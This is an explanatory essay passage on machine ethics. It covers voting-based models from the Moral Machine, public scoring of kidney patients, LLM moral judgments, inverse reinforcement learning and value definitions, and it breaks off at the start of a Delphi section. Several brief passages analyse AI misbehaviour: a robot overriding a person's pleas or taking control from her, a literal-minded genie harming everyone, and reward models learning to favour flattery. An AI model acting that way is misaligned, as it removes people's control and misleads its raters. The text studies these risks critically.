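Noothigattu and colleagues checked how often this kind of conflict occurs. The average weights gave the same winner as a simulated vote in 98.2% of 3,000 test dilemmas with two outcomes. With ten outcomes, the figure was 95.1%. Averaging therefore rarely changes the result in practice, and it lets the car decide in a fraction of a second, which it could not do if it had to run a million models.

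Averaging also has a theoretical advantage over majority voting, which can form a cycle, as it did when three people ranked three road accidents by different criteria. The average weights give every outcome a single score, so they can't produce a cycle. Noothigattu and his co-workers also prove that, although the choice of voting rule can normally change which outcome wins, all the common rules accept the highest-scoring outcome once a single model of this kind represents the voters.

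However, the 98.2% figure comes from comparing one calculation with another. It doesn't show that the car does what the voters want, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would choose in a new dilemma. Each voter's model is probably poor, since it rests on only about 14 choices. In a test with 20 simulated voters, whose true weights the researchers knew, the collective decision was right 84.3% of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4% with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out over a million voters. This is reasonable if the errors are random, but errors that most voters make in the same direction won't cancel out.

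A Pittsburgh charity used the same approach to decide where to send donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees voted, many of them answering as many as 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. A small group of people who know the problem may be a better source of weights than a million members of the public.

### What a click can't express

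A visitor to the Moral Machine who thinks that cars should never take age into account cannot say so directly. She can ignore age and choose by some other rule, such as always staying on course, and the model will then give her an age weight near zero. But averaging her weight with other voters' weights only reduces the influence of age and does not rule it out. If half the voters give a child an extra weight of 1 and the other half give 0 because they think it is wrong to count age at all, the average is 0.5 and the car still favours children.

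The visitor also can't ask for a lottery or say that she doesn't know. Every outcome on the site is certain, but Awad and colleagues themselves point out that cars will more often have to divide up risks. For example, a car might pass closer to a cyclist to leave more room for a lorry. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the data contain no probabilities or degrees of harm. A designer could multiply the weights by the chance of each death, but people don't always treat a small risk as a small fraction of a death, as Norcross's headache example suggested.

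The choice of features is also contentious. Noothigattu and colleagues question whether a car should use gender and profession to decide who dies. Their model uses both because the website included them. The website did not include race, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that leaving race out is itself an ethical choice. The resulting values are then neither an accurate picture of the culture nor the product of an ethical principle. This seems right, but it is a reason to defend the choice openly rather than to add race.

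The same paper notes that Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that their system makes "credible" decisions, and that a credible decision need not be ethical. The system maximises "utility", but this does not make it ethical by utilitarian standards. Utilitarians mean the well-being of everyone an act affects, while "utility" in this model measures whom the voters would rather spare. If voters spare executives over homeless people, the model will assign executives more utility, regardless of what either group stands to lose.

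### Fixing a consensus in place

Even if the weights captured today's opinions perfectly, those opinions might change. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, argue that machines built on a moral consensus could make it harder to move beyond that consensus. People prefer machines that judge as they do, so companies have a commercial reason to build in prevailing views. People also come to rely on systems that usually seem right, as pilots do on autopilots, and stop questioning them. Moral progress has mostly happened when a minority persuaded the majority, but a minority can't change a decision by persuading people who have left it to a machine.

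They compare this with English employment law, where some rules written for masters and servants survived long after the relationship had changed, partly because newer laws relied on the older ones. They count moral change as progress if it makes catastrophic suffering much less likely without a matching increase in human rights violations. Their main example is climate change, where they consider prevailing norms inadequate.

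Engineers could build in more progressive values instead, but Kenward and Sinclair see two difficulties. An engineer who picks the values can't claim the democratic legitimacy that comes from reflecting what most people think. People may also reject the machine's advice, because they tend to resent anyone who seems to claim the moral high ground, and they tend to discount the views of outsiders. Kenward and Sinclair say they know of no research on whether people resent machines in this way.

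Designers could also repeat the survey every few years and refit the weights. That would be enough if people's opinions developed independently of the machines, but Kenward and Sinclair doubt that they do. Their worry is more plausible for a machine that gives advice every day than for a car that chooses between victims once in a million journeys.

### Scoring kidney patients

A patient who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate but has an incompatible blood type. A kidney exchange finds such pairs who can swap donors. Software does the matching because there are far too many possible combinations for people to search, and it uses weights that favour some patients over others. A committee often sets these weights. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) described this process as ad hoc and often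 opaque, and tried asking the public instead.

The kidney researchers, unlike the designers of the Moral Machine, began by asking people which features should count. One hundred people recruited online each listed four attributes that a kidney allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Eighty said age should count and 10 said it shouldn't. For health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, the numbers were 53 and 5, and for general health 44 and 9. Only 18 mentioned dependents such as children. The researchers kept the top three. They had used age as an example in the question, which probably raised its total, and they think more people would have accepted criminal record as a factor if asked about it directly.

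They then gave each attribute two values, which makes eight possible patients, and showed all 28 pairs to 289 new participants. In every pair, the participant had to choose who should get the kidney. The researchers turned these 8,092 choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. If patient i has score p(i), then:

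P(i chosen over j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the highest at 1.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other major health problems | How often participants chose this patient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
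| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Heavy drinking counted against a patient more than cancer in remission did. Participants may have been blaming the drinkers, or they may have expected the new kidney to fail sooner. Either reason would produce the same scores, though a doctor could correct a mistaken expectation about the kidney.

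The scores measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another, not how strongly, so the table doesn't show that the first patient's life is worth four times as much as the second's. Noothigattu and colleagues call this the main weakness of using such scores as weights. If everyone thought the first patient very slightly more deserving, everyone would choose her, and the ratio between the scores would be enormous.

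### Breaking ties

Freedman and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney, treating them all alike, so it will never save one favoured patient instead of two others. It then chooses the way of reaching that number that has the highest total score.

Suppose a patient with blood type A has a donor with type B, and two patients with type B each have a donor with type A. The first patient's donor can give a kidney to only one of the other two, so two people get transplants whichever the program picks. If the two type B patients differ only in age, and one is 30 and the other 70, the program picks the younger.

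The sizes of the scores can still matter when the options differ in several patients. If the program must choose between saving the patients in the top and bottom rows of the table and saving two patients like the one in the second row, the table's scores favour the first option by 1.003 to 0.472. Freedman and her co-workers also tried scores with the same order but equal, tiny gaps, running from 1 down to 0.993. Those scores favour the second option by 1.998 to 1.993. In their simulations, the two sets of scores led to almost the same matches, so in practice the matches depend almost entirely on the order of the scores.

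The simulations covered five years of daily matching and ran 20 times. About 62% of patients found a match whether or not the program used the scores. With the scores, it matched patients of the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as those of the lowest-scoring type. Nearly all of the difference fell on pairs that were hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. Using the public's preferences to break ties therefore most affects the patients who already have the poorest chances.

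Freedman and colleagues present this as a demonstration and advise against using their scores in a real exchange. A real policy would need to cover more than two ages and draw on medical advice about prognosis and the views of patients, donors and surgeons. Leaving out attributes that most people reject, such as race, keeps the program from learning to use them directly, but other attributes can still carry a hidden bias. Even so, anyone can inspect a table of eight scores and object to it, which is harder to do with weights a committee has set in private.

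### The same question twice

Both projects questioned each person once. If people would answer differently next week, the weights partly reflect the day of the survey. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler and co-workers asked the same people the same kidney questions in several sessions. They report that some answers changed, and that models trained on different sessions with the same participants differed significantly. They warn that a tool built on one session may not act on the person's values.

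The models assume some inconsistency. A voter like Ann, who has a 79% chance of sparing the three adults, would give different answers on two occasions about a third of the time (2 × 0.79 × 0.21), even if her values never changed. With enough questions, the model would still recover her weights. Changes in the weights themselves are more serious. They could mean that she has thought again and reached a better view, or that she never had a settled view and made one up for each survey. The designer would want the latest answers in the first case and should distrust all of them in the second, but can't tell from the choices alone which case applies.

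*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) gathered people's kidney allocation preferences over two weeks and found that models of individuals predicted choices better than models of the group. Combining many people's choices might offset individual changes of mind, but it also hides lasting differences between people.

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani and co-workers interviewed people about kidney allocation. They explained dialysis and the shortage of kidneys to each participant, presented three pairs of patients, and discussed how the participant decided. They asked people to see themselves as recommending a policy as well as choosing a patient. Such interviews can reveal reasoning that a set of weights doesn't capture.

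For example, someone might ignore small differences in age. Suppose she gives the kidney to the younger patient if the gap is at least ten years, and otherwise to the one who drinks less. She has three patients to compare:

- Dan is 30 and has five drinks a day.
- Eve is 38 and has three drinks a day.
- Fay is 46 and has one drink a day.

When two patients are eight years apart, she chooses the one who drinks less, so she chooses Eve over Dan and Fay over Eve. But Dan is 16 years younger than Fay, so she chooses Dan over Fay. Her rule is easy to state and she follows it perfectly, yet her choices form a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. A model with weights would treat one of the three choices as an error. If she heard about the cycle, she might agree that her rule was flawed, but she would have to decide how to change it.

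### Language models on the road

Researchers have since put both kinds of choice to large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Nobody gave these models the weights from either survey, but they might have picked up similar preferences from what people write.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of these models on up to 10,000 Moral Machine accidents each. He calculated how much each of the nine factors affected a model's choices, then measured the distance between those nine numbers and the human ones. If a model matched people on every factor except age, and the effect of age was 0.19 instead of 0.49, the distance would be 0.30.

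Larger models, meaning those with more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), were closer to people. The models ranged from 270 million to a trillion parameters. Distance was roughly proportional to size to the power of −0.10, so a model ten times larger is about 21% closer, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. Size explained half of the variation in distance. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, mainly when they were small. Takemoto's fitted formula implies that reasoning reduces the distance by about 30% for a model with a billion parameters, but by only about 9% for one with a hundred billion.

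Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the study could easily have missed a gradual improvement. The sizes of the commercial models are estimates made by people outside the companies. Larger models also tend to have better designs and more expensive training, so size may not be the cause.

A more basic difficulty is that a smaller distance may not mean better alignment. Takemoto describes it that way, while acknowledging that the human figures come mostly from people in Western countries and aren't a universal standard. A model that learned to spare the young as often as the website's visitors do would move closer to the human average, but further from the German rule against considering age and from the typical preferences of the Eastern cluster.

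### Language models and the coin

In the kidney task, language models differed from people in how they weighed the patients' attributes and in how sure they seemed. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared several prominent models' choices with those people had made in earlier studies. The patients differed in attributes such as age, health, drinking habits and number of dependents. Some tests also included the option of flipping a coin.

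The models' priorities differed sharply from people's. In *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State University article (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini said that the models focus on a single factor, such as drinking, while people balance several. People also often expressed indecision, but the models almost never chose to flip a coin.

Hosseini suggests that people may choose the coin flip to avoid responsibility for the decision. They might also think that the patients have equal claims, or that they know too little about the patients to choose between them. Someone who knows too little needs more information, while someone who thinks the claims are equal may want a real lottery.

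A machine that always decides the same way has the advantage of treating like cases alike, but it also turns a slight preference into a fixed rule. By the scores in the table of kidney patients, about 60% of people would choose a healthy 30-year-old who has five drinks a day over a healthy 70-year-old who has one a month. Freedman and colleagues' program would break a tie between them in favour of the 30-year-old every time, whereas a lottery weighted by the scores would give the 70-year-old about a 40% chance. The program therefore also has the overconfidence that Hosseini finds in language models, though in this case the designers chose it.

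The behaviour of language models can be at least partly corrected. Dickerson and colleagues trained models a little further on examples of human choices, adjusting only a limited part of each network. This often made both the models' decisions and their use of indecision more like people's. Such training needs examples from people who were free not to choose, an option that neither the Moral Machine's visitors nor Freedman's participants had.

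## Inferring values from behaviour: an impossibility result

People who fill in a survey about kidneys know that someone is recording their choices. A machine could instead watch what people do in ordinary life and work out what they are trying to achieve. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assume that the observed behaviour is the best possible and look for the reward function it maximises.

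The reward function is useful because it carries over to new situations. A machine that had inferred a cyclist's destination could find another route if a road closed, which it could not do by copying her turns. It might even find a better route than hers.

### One route, many rewards

Suppose Nora cycles to work through a park, which takes 15 minutes, although the road takes only 10. If each minute of travel subtracts 1 point, riding through the park must be worth more than 5 points to her. But 6, 60 and 600 points are all consistent with her choice. A reward of zero for everything is also consistent with it, as Mario Martin notes in his lecture slides, because every route would then be equally good. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour stand out most from the alternatives, which rules out a reward of zero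 for everything.

Watching Nora for longer also helps. If she still rides through the park when a detour makes that journey 20 minutes, but takes the road when the detour makes it 25, the park is worth between 10 and 15 points to her. Doubling all the numbers would fit her choices equally well, but this doesn't matter, because her options stay in the same order.

This works only if Nora is good at getting what she wants. She may wrongly believe that the park is quicker, or she may have stopped thinking about her route years ago. Many later methods allow for random mistakes by assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Researchers call this noisy rationality, and the model used to put a price on electric shocks relied on it. But many mistakes aren't random. If someone who wants to stop smoking lights a cigarette every morning, a program that assumes noisy rationality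 will infer that she values smoking highly.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn about someone's values without knowing how rational she is. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R represents what she wants. The planner p turns R into a policy π, which specifies what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour if:

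p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. It can predict everything she does, so watching her for longer would teach it nothing. Yet any reward function can be part of an explanation, because there is always some planner that would turn it into the same policy. Three explanations are especially simple:

- She gets a reward for doing exactly what she does, and she always chooses the act with the highest reward.
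- She gets the opposite reward, and she always chooses the act with the lowest.
- She wants nothing and acts from habit, so her policy would be the same whatever the reward.

The first two explanations predict the same acts, because maximising R is equivalent to minimising −R. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any explanation gives another that predicts the same acts.

A machine that picks the wrong one of these explanations could do a great deal of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the worst loss possible. Suppose one of two buttons is worth 1 to Nora and the other −1. Pressing the wrong one loses 2 points compared with pressing the right one. If the machine has no idea which is which, it can limit its average loss to 1 point by tossing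 a coin, but it can't guarantee a smaller one.

### A refusal to push

The same ambiguity affects moral judgments. Suppose Ruth refuses to push a large person off the footbridge to save five people, and let each death count as −1. Here are four explanations of her refusal:

| Explanation | Reward if she refuses | Reward if she pushes | How she chooses | What a machine that maximised this reward would do |
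|---|---|---|---|---|
| She values not killing, so killing someone as a means costs a further 10 | −5 | −11 | She picks the higher number | Refuse |
| She values only lives but is biased | −5 | −1 | She wrongly subtracts 10 for killing someone as a means, then picks the higher number | Push |
| Her values are the reverse of the first row's | 5 | 11 | She picks the lower number | Push |
| She has no values | 0 | 0 | She follows a habit | Either |

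The last two look absurd, but the first two are both serious accounts of why people refuse. Both subtract 10 for killing someone as a means, but one treats this as part of what Ruth values and the other as a mistake in how she decides. Because they subtract the same amount, they predict the same act in every case. Both predict, for example, that she would flip the switch, where the death is a side effect.

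The two accounts have different implications for what a machine should do on Ruth's behalf. Under the first, it should leave the person on the bridge alone, while under the second, it should push, even if Ruth begs it not to, because the same bias would explain her begging. Armstrong and Mindermann accept the general implication that a robot best serving an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her.

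To choose between the two accounts, a designer has to assume which part of Ruth's judgment is error. Greene's debunking argument would let the designer treat the influence of personal force as error, since few people would defend it as a reason. But Ruth's 10 points depend on whether someone uses a person as a means, and many philosophers think using a person that way is an excellent reason to refuse. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to Hume's claim that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. A complete record of Ruth's conduct would describe what she does, but the designer would need a standard from outside the record to call any of it a mistake.

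### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this principle favours the absurd explanations of Ruth's behaviour rather than ruling them out.

Here, the complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits Ruth must contain enough information to reproduce her policy, since running the planner on the reward produces that policy. So no explanation that fits her can be much shorter than the shortest description of her policy. The habit explanation is that description plus an instruction to ignore the reward, so it is about as short as an explanation can be.

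The intended explanation also has to separate her values from her errors, which probably takes extra information. Suppose the policy takes a million bits to describe, the habit explanation adds 100, and the intended explanation adds 5,000. A common way of applying Occam's razor halves an explanation's initial probability for each extra bit. The intended explanation would then start out 2^4,900 times less probable than the habit explanation, and no observation of her behaviour could change that ratio, because both predict the same acts.

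Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the intended explanation is longer. They point out how much detail an account of human error needs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need to include the size of every such bias. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. These are good reasons to expect a long explanation, but someone may still find a short one.

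Even then, simplicity couldn't distinguish Ruth's values from their opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a couple of minus signs to the program, so the two explanations would be about equally probable. If the machine averaged the two rewards equally, they would cancel out and leave it with no guidance.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in some language the intended explanation is very short, but a designer would already need to know the explanation to pick that language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still favours habit, which takes hardly any longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out all three of the simplest explanations, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which Ruth acts from habit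 in half of situations and gets a reward for whatever she does in the rest.

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They think inferring values from behaviour may still be possible, but designers have to supply some of these assumptions.

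### Learning people's mistakes

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores whether a machine could learn both the planner and the reward from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one promising attempt, in which a program starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. A machine could also learn the planner first, from tasks with a known goal. If we know that a chess player wants to win, we can learn from her losing moves how she goes wrong.

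Both approaches avoid the impossibility result by making assumptions. In chess, assuming the goal is harmless because nobody disputes what it is. But no practice dilemma exists in which everyone agrees about what Ruth should want. Her mistakes in chess may also not resemble her moral mistakes, if she makes any. Assuming that people are nearly rational would favour the first explanation of her refusal, which attributes no mistake to her. But it would also treat a firm and consistent racial prejudice as one of a person's values.

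Designers can instead model particular mistakes that psychologists have documented. For instance, Owain Evans and colleagues wrote programs that infer a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Such a program might infer that the smoker gives too much weight to the next ten minutes.

This depends on choosing the right bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares programs given the correct type of irrationality with programs that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself, which sometimes made the reward easier to infer. In one example, a person who can look only four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A program that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much to her as the distant one, or more.

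### Small errors in the model of the person

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much errors in the model affect the inferred values. Hong and Bhatia (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a small bias in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

A calculation shows how this can happen. Under one version of noisy rationality, the probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much more the person values A. If she chooses A 99.9% of the time, d is 6.9. If a slight bias that the model omits raises this to 99.9999%, the program infers a d of 13.8. The rate at which she chooses A has risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the inferred difference has doubled. If the bias made her choose A every time, the inferred difference would be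 infinite.

Hong and Bhatia consider their second result more important. Under assumptions they regard as reasonable, the error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person, so halving the model's error halves the largest possible error in the reward. They checked their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

Hong and Bhatia's result is encouraging for anyone trying to improve models of how people make decisions, and it doesn't conflict with the impossibility result. They show that, under their assumptions, a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that Ruth's behaviour can't establish which model is correct. The two accounts of Ruth predict her behaviour equally well, so better predictions wouldn't help a designer choose between them.

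### Asking people what they value

A designer could also ask Ruth. If she said she froze and wished she had pushed, most people would favour the second explanation. If she said pushing would have been murder, most would favour the first.

*Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, a forum post, sketches a way to combine such statements. The machine considers every statement about values that a person might agree to, estimates how strongly she holds it, and works out which rewards it supports. It then adds these up:

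total reward = sum of (strength of the statement × its support for a reward × that reward)

Someone who likes bacon and wants to stay slim would get a reward function that gives some weight to both. The method also distinguishes not caring about something from wanting the opposite. If she says that she isn't worried about her weight, the machine reduces the reward for slimness, but never below zero, so it doesn't start trying to make her fat.

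What people say about their values is also behaviour, and taking it at face value assumes that they know their own values and report them honestly. Still, using statements seems better than using conduct alone, because people can disown what they do. The forum post says the machine needs "the right normative assumptions" to work out how strongly someone holds a value. In the post's example, the answer depends on wording. A person with no opinion on liposuction might oppose it after reading that "lazy people" use it to cheat, but accept it after reading that "efficient people" use it to optimise.

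People can also be wrong about their reasons. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking the men to explain their choice. Few noticed, and those who didn't readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. One said he liked the woman's smile, although he had chosen a solemn-faced woman. If Ruth's explanation of her refusal is similarly unreliable, asking her won't settle which account is right.

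### Writing the values down

Muehlhauser and Helm argue that human values are too complex for designers to write down directly, though designers might prefer to do so if they have to supply assumptions anyway. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an all-powerful Golem Genie, named after a creature from Jewish folklore that carries out its orders literally. The genie will enforce whatever moral theory you give it throughout the universe forever.

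If you tell the genie to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that each repeat a single blissful experience. If you tell it to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. Telling it to satisfy people's desires is no safer, because it could rewire their brains so that they only want to lie on the ground. A rule against harming people fails when every available act harms someone, and "harm" would also need a definition.

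These examples are persuasive against any single simple theory. But much of the danger arises because nobody can correct the genie, so they are weaker evidence about a machine whose makers can revise its instructions when it does something terrible. Muehlhauser and Helm also cite evidence that people's values are complicated and hidden from them, some of which has not held up. For instance, they report that an undetectable amount of fart spray in a room significantly affects people's moral judgments, but the later analysis of disgust experiments found no effect after correcting for unpublished results. The experiment with the swapped photographs supports their case better.

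### Looking for values in the brain

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, and looking inside their heads might reveal those reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is playing so confidently that he may have a better one. She calls, matching his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have worked out from his confidence that she will probably lose. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see which calculation she made. But a brain has no labelled variables, so someone would still have to decide which brain activity represents what she wants.

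Like Cushman, Muehlhauser and Helm distinguish a model-based system, which predicts the results of actions, from a model-free one, which doesn't. They propose that people may have a consistent but "hidden" utility function in the model-based system, and that their choices look inconsistent because the cruder model-free system interferes. Researchers could then infer people's values from the model-based system and treat the influence of the model-free one as error.

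If Cushman is right that aversion to violent acts comes partly from the stored values of those acts, this proposal would count at least some of Ruth's reluctance as error, and so it favours the second explanation. Muehlhauser and Helm trust the model-based system because they think people would prefer it if they understood their own brains. Some would, but Ruth might reply that a reluctance to kill is most valuable when a person concludes from a clever calculation that they should kill.

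Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, also looks for values in the brain, but counts more of what he finds there as values. He thinks defining values as preferences ignores what happens inside a person. In one test, children are shown a tray with two treats and a tray with five, and get the treats from the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats and so get two, even though they understand the rule. Their choices suggest that they prefer fewer treats, which is presumably false.

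Preferences also don't show how to apply an old value to something new. American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1946. A machine that knew that people preferred the old rule, but not why, couldn't tell whether they would mind the change.

Sotala bases his definition on the value function from reinforcement learning. A reward is what someone gets now, and the value of a situation is the total reward they can expect from then on. Value can spread backwards from a bad event to whatever leads to it. Suppose an assault counts as −10, and each step back keeps 90% of the value. The street where it happened then gets −9, and the corner that leads to the street gets −8.1. Sotala proposes that people's values are concepts that have become associated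 with good or bad feelings in roughly this way, and that people care about for their own sake.

On this definition, Ruth's horror at pushing someone and her horror at five deaths are both values, and neither is simply an error. The machine would have to predict how she would resolve the conflict, perhaps by thinking about each person in turn until one side felt right. Sotala acknowledges that the result could depend on the order in which she considered dilemmas. He also focuses on what people like rather than what they want, because wants without liking resemble compulsions. This choice is sensible, but it is another normative assumption.

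Sotala's definition has less evidence behind it than its scientific vocabulary suggests. He says that it isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that it wouldn't have predicted that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgments. Still, it shows that brain research alone can settle little. Sotala draws on much of the same research about learning as Muehlhauser and Helm, but his proposal would treat Ruth's reluctance differently from theirs.

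### What people would want if they knew more

Some philosophers define a person's good by what she would want under better conditions, such as having all the relevant facts. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend this approach for machines. They give the example of Mary, who wants cake but wishes she didn't. A machine that served her idealised preferences could take that wish into account, while one that looked only at what she ate would keep bringing her cake.

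In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a machine that would act on the wishes all of humanity would share if people "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". He called these wishes humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

This has an advantage over learning from present choices because it leaves room for moral progress. Kenward and Sinclair feared that machines would lock in today's consensus, but an idealised majority might reject that consensus. Better information could also reduce disagreement. If two people worship different gods and both learn that neither god exists, they have one less source of disagreement.

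Muehlhauser and Helm list many open questions, including whose values to extrapolate, by what method, and whether people's values would converge. The evidence on convergence isn't encouraging. Even professional philosophers judge trolley cases differently depending on the order they see them in, and they still disagree about using people as a means. But they aren't fully informed, and nobody knows whether they would agree if they were.

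Idealisation also doesn't remove the need to separate values from errors. To predict what Ruth would want without her biases, a machine must know whether her refusal to kill is a bias. It could decide this using her own wishes about herself, as with Mary and the cake. But it would have to infer those wishes from what she says and does, so the impossibility result would apply to them too.

### What alignment papers mean by "values"

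Researchers who build AI systems often do so without defining values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026). They started from four influential papers, found 576 that cited them between 2016 and 2024, and kept those in which values were a central concern. At least two team members read each paper and answered the same questions about it.

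| Finding | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Do not define or describe values | 79% |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% |
| Use preferences in place of values | 82% |
| Base values on principles | 9% |
| Use some form of utility maximisation | 87% |
| Do not say which group's values to follow | 91% |

Some of these figures are less certain than they look. Readers agreed 75% of the time about whether a paper defined values, but they would often have agreed by chance. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored only 0.22. They scored 0.47 on whether papers relied on preferences or principles. The choice of papers probably also raised the figure for preferences, because all four starting papers concern training AI systems with human feedback, and papers that cite them are likely to use the same methods.

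In a typical method of this kind, a language model produces two answers to a question, people or other models choose the better one, and a program fits a reward function to the choices. This resembles the kidney survey, with answers in place of patients. The method also needs a normative assumption, usually that, apart from random noise, the raters' choices reflect what they value. If raters tend to choose answers that flatter them, the reward function will favour flattery unless a designer decides that this preference is a mistake.

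## Delphi: training a network on people's moral verdicts

A program that learns from raters' choices doesn't need anyone to write down the rules behind those choices, which is an advantage if the philosophers John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy are right that nobody could. But if moral judgments follow no rules, it is hard to see what a program could learn from them.

### Is there a pattern to learn?

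McDowell defended the uncodifiability thesis in his 1979 essay "Virtue and Reason". He argued that however carefully people draw up a moral code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong to them. Someone who adds an exception for customers who have dropped a spoon will soon need another. On his view, a kind person sees what the situation requires of her without working from a code.

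McDowell also doubted that people who didn't share a community's concerns could predict how it would use a word like "cruel". The acts people call cruel may have nothing in common except their cruelty. A joke that is friendly at a party can be cruel at a funeral, and a list of neutral facts that separated all the cruel jokes from the friendly ones might never end.

Dancy defends particularism, the view that morality doesn't depend on principles at all. His main argument is that a fact can be a reason for an act in one case and not in another. For example, the fact that you borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to give it back to her, but it no longer is if you learn that she stole the book from a library.

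This counts against any formula that gives each fact a fixed weight, as the Moral Machine's voting model did, but it doesn't rule out every formula. Let b be 1 if you borrowed the book from your friend and 0 otherwise, and let s be 1 if she stole it and 0 otherwise. Then b × (1 − s) is 1 when you have a reason to return the book to her and 0 when you don't. Dancy can reply that further facts could keep changing the answer.

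In 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against the particularists that the non-moral features of right acts must form a pattern, even if nobody can state it. People learn words like "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of examples, then apply them to new cases. Two acts that are alike in every other respect can't differ in whether they are right, so people must be responding to the acts' non-moral features. If those features formed no pattern, the examples would be no guide to new cases, and people couldn't learn the words.

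Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem to be right that a pattern exists, because people have no separate sense organ for wrongness and must work it out from the other features of the case. This holds even if, as McDowell's defenders can say, wrong acts have their wrongness in common and a good upbringing teaches people to see it. But the pattern may be far too complicated for anyone to use as a rule, and McDowell could accept a pattern of that kind.

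A trained network bears on this dispute because it is a fixed calculation that turns a description into a verdict. If it predicted people's verdicts on new cases well, that would be good evidence that those verdicts follow a pattern that can be learned from a finite number of examples. Success wouldn't provide a moral code, since nobody can read billions of numbers as principles. It also wouldn't refute McDowell's claim about outsiders, because a network trained on a great deal of human writing is hardly an outsider, and descriptions that include words like "stole" already contain some moral judgment. If the network failed, the reason might only be that it was too small or had too few examples.

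### From ETHICS to the Norm Bank

An early large test of this kind was ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and co-workers released in 2020. Its five tasks cover justice, deontology, virtue, utilitarianism and everyday moral judgment. The cases are meant to be clear-cut. In three of the tasks, the cases come in groups of four or five that differ only slightly, and a model scores only if it gets the whole group right. This partly tests whether a model's judgments stay stable when the wording changes in irrelevant ways.

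A year later, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, described Delphi, a network built mainly at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments drawn mostly from four existing datasets:

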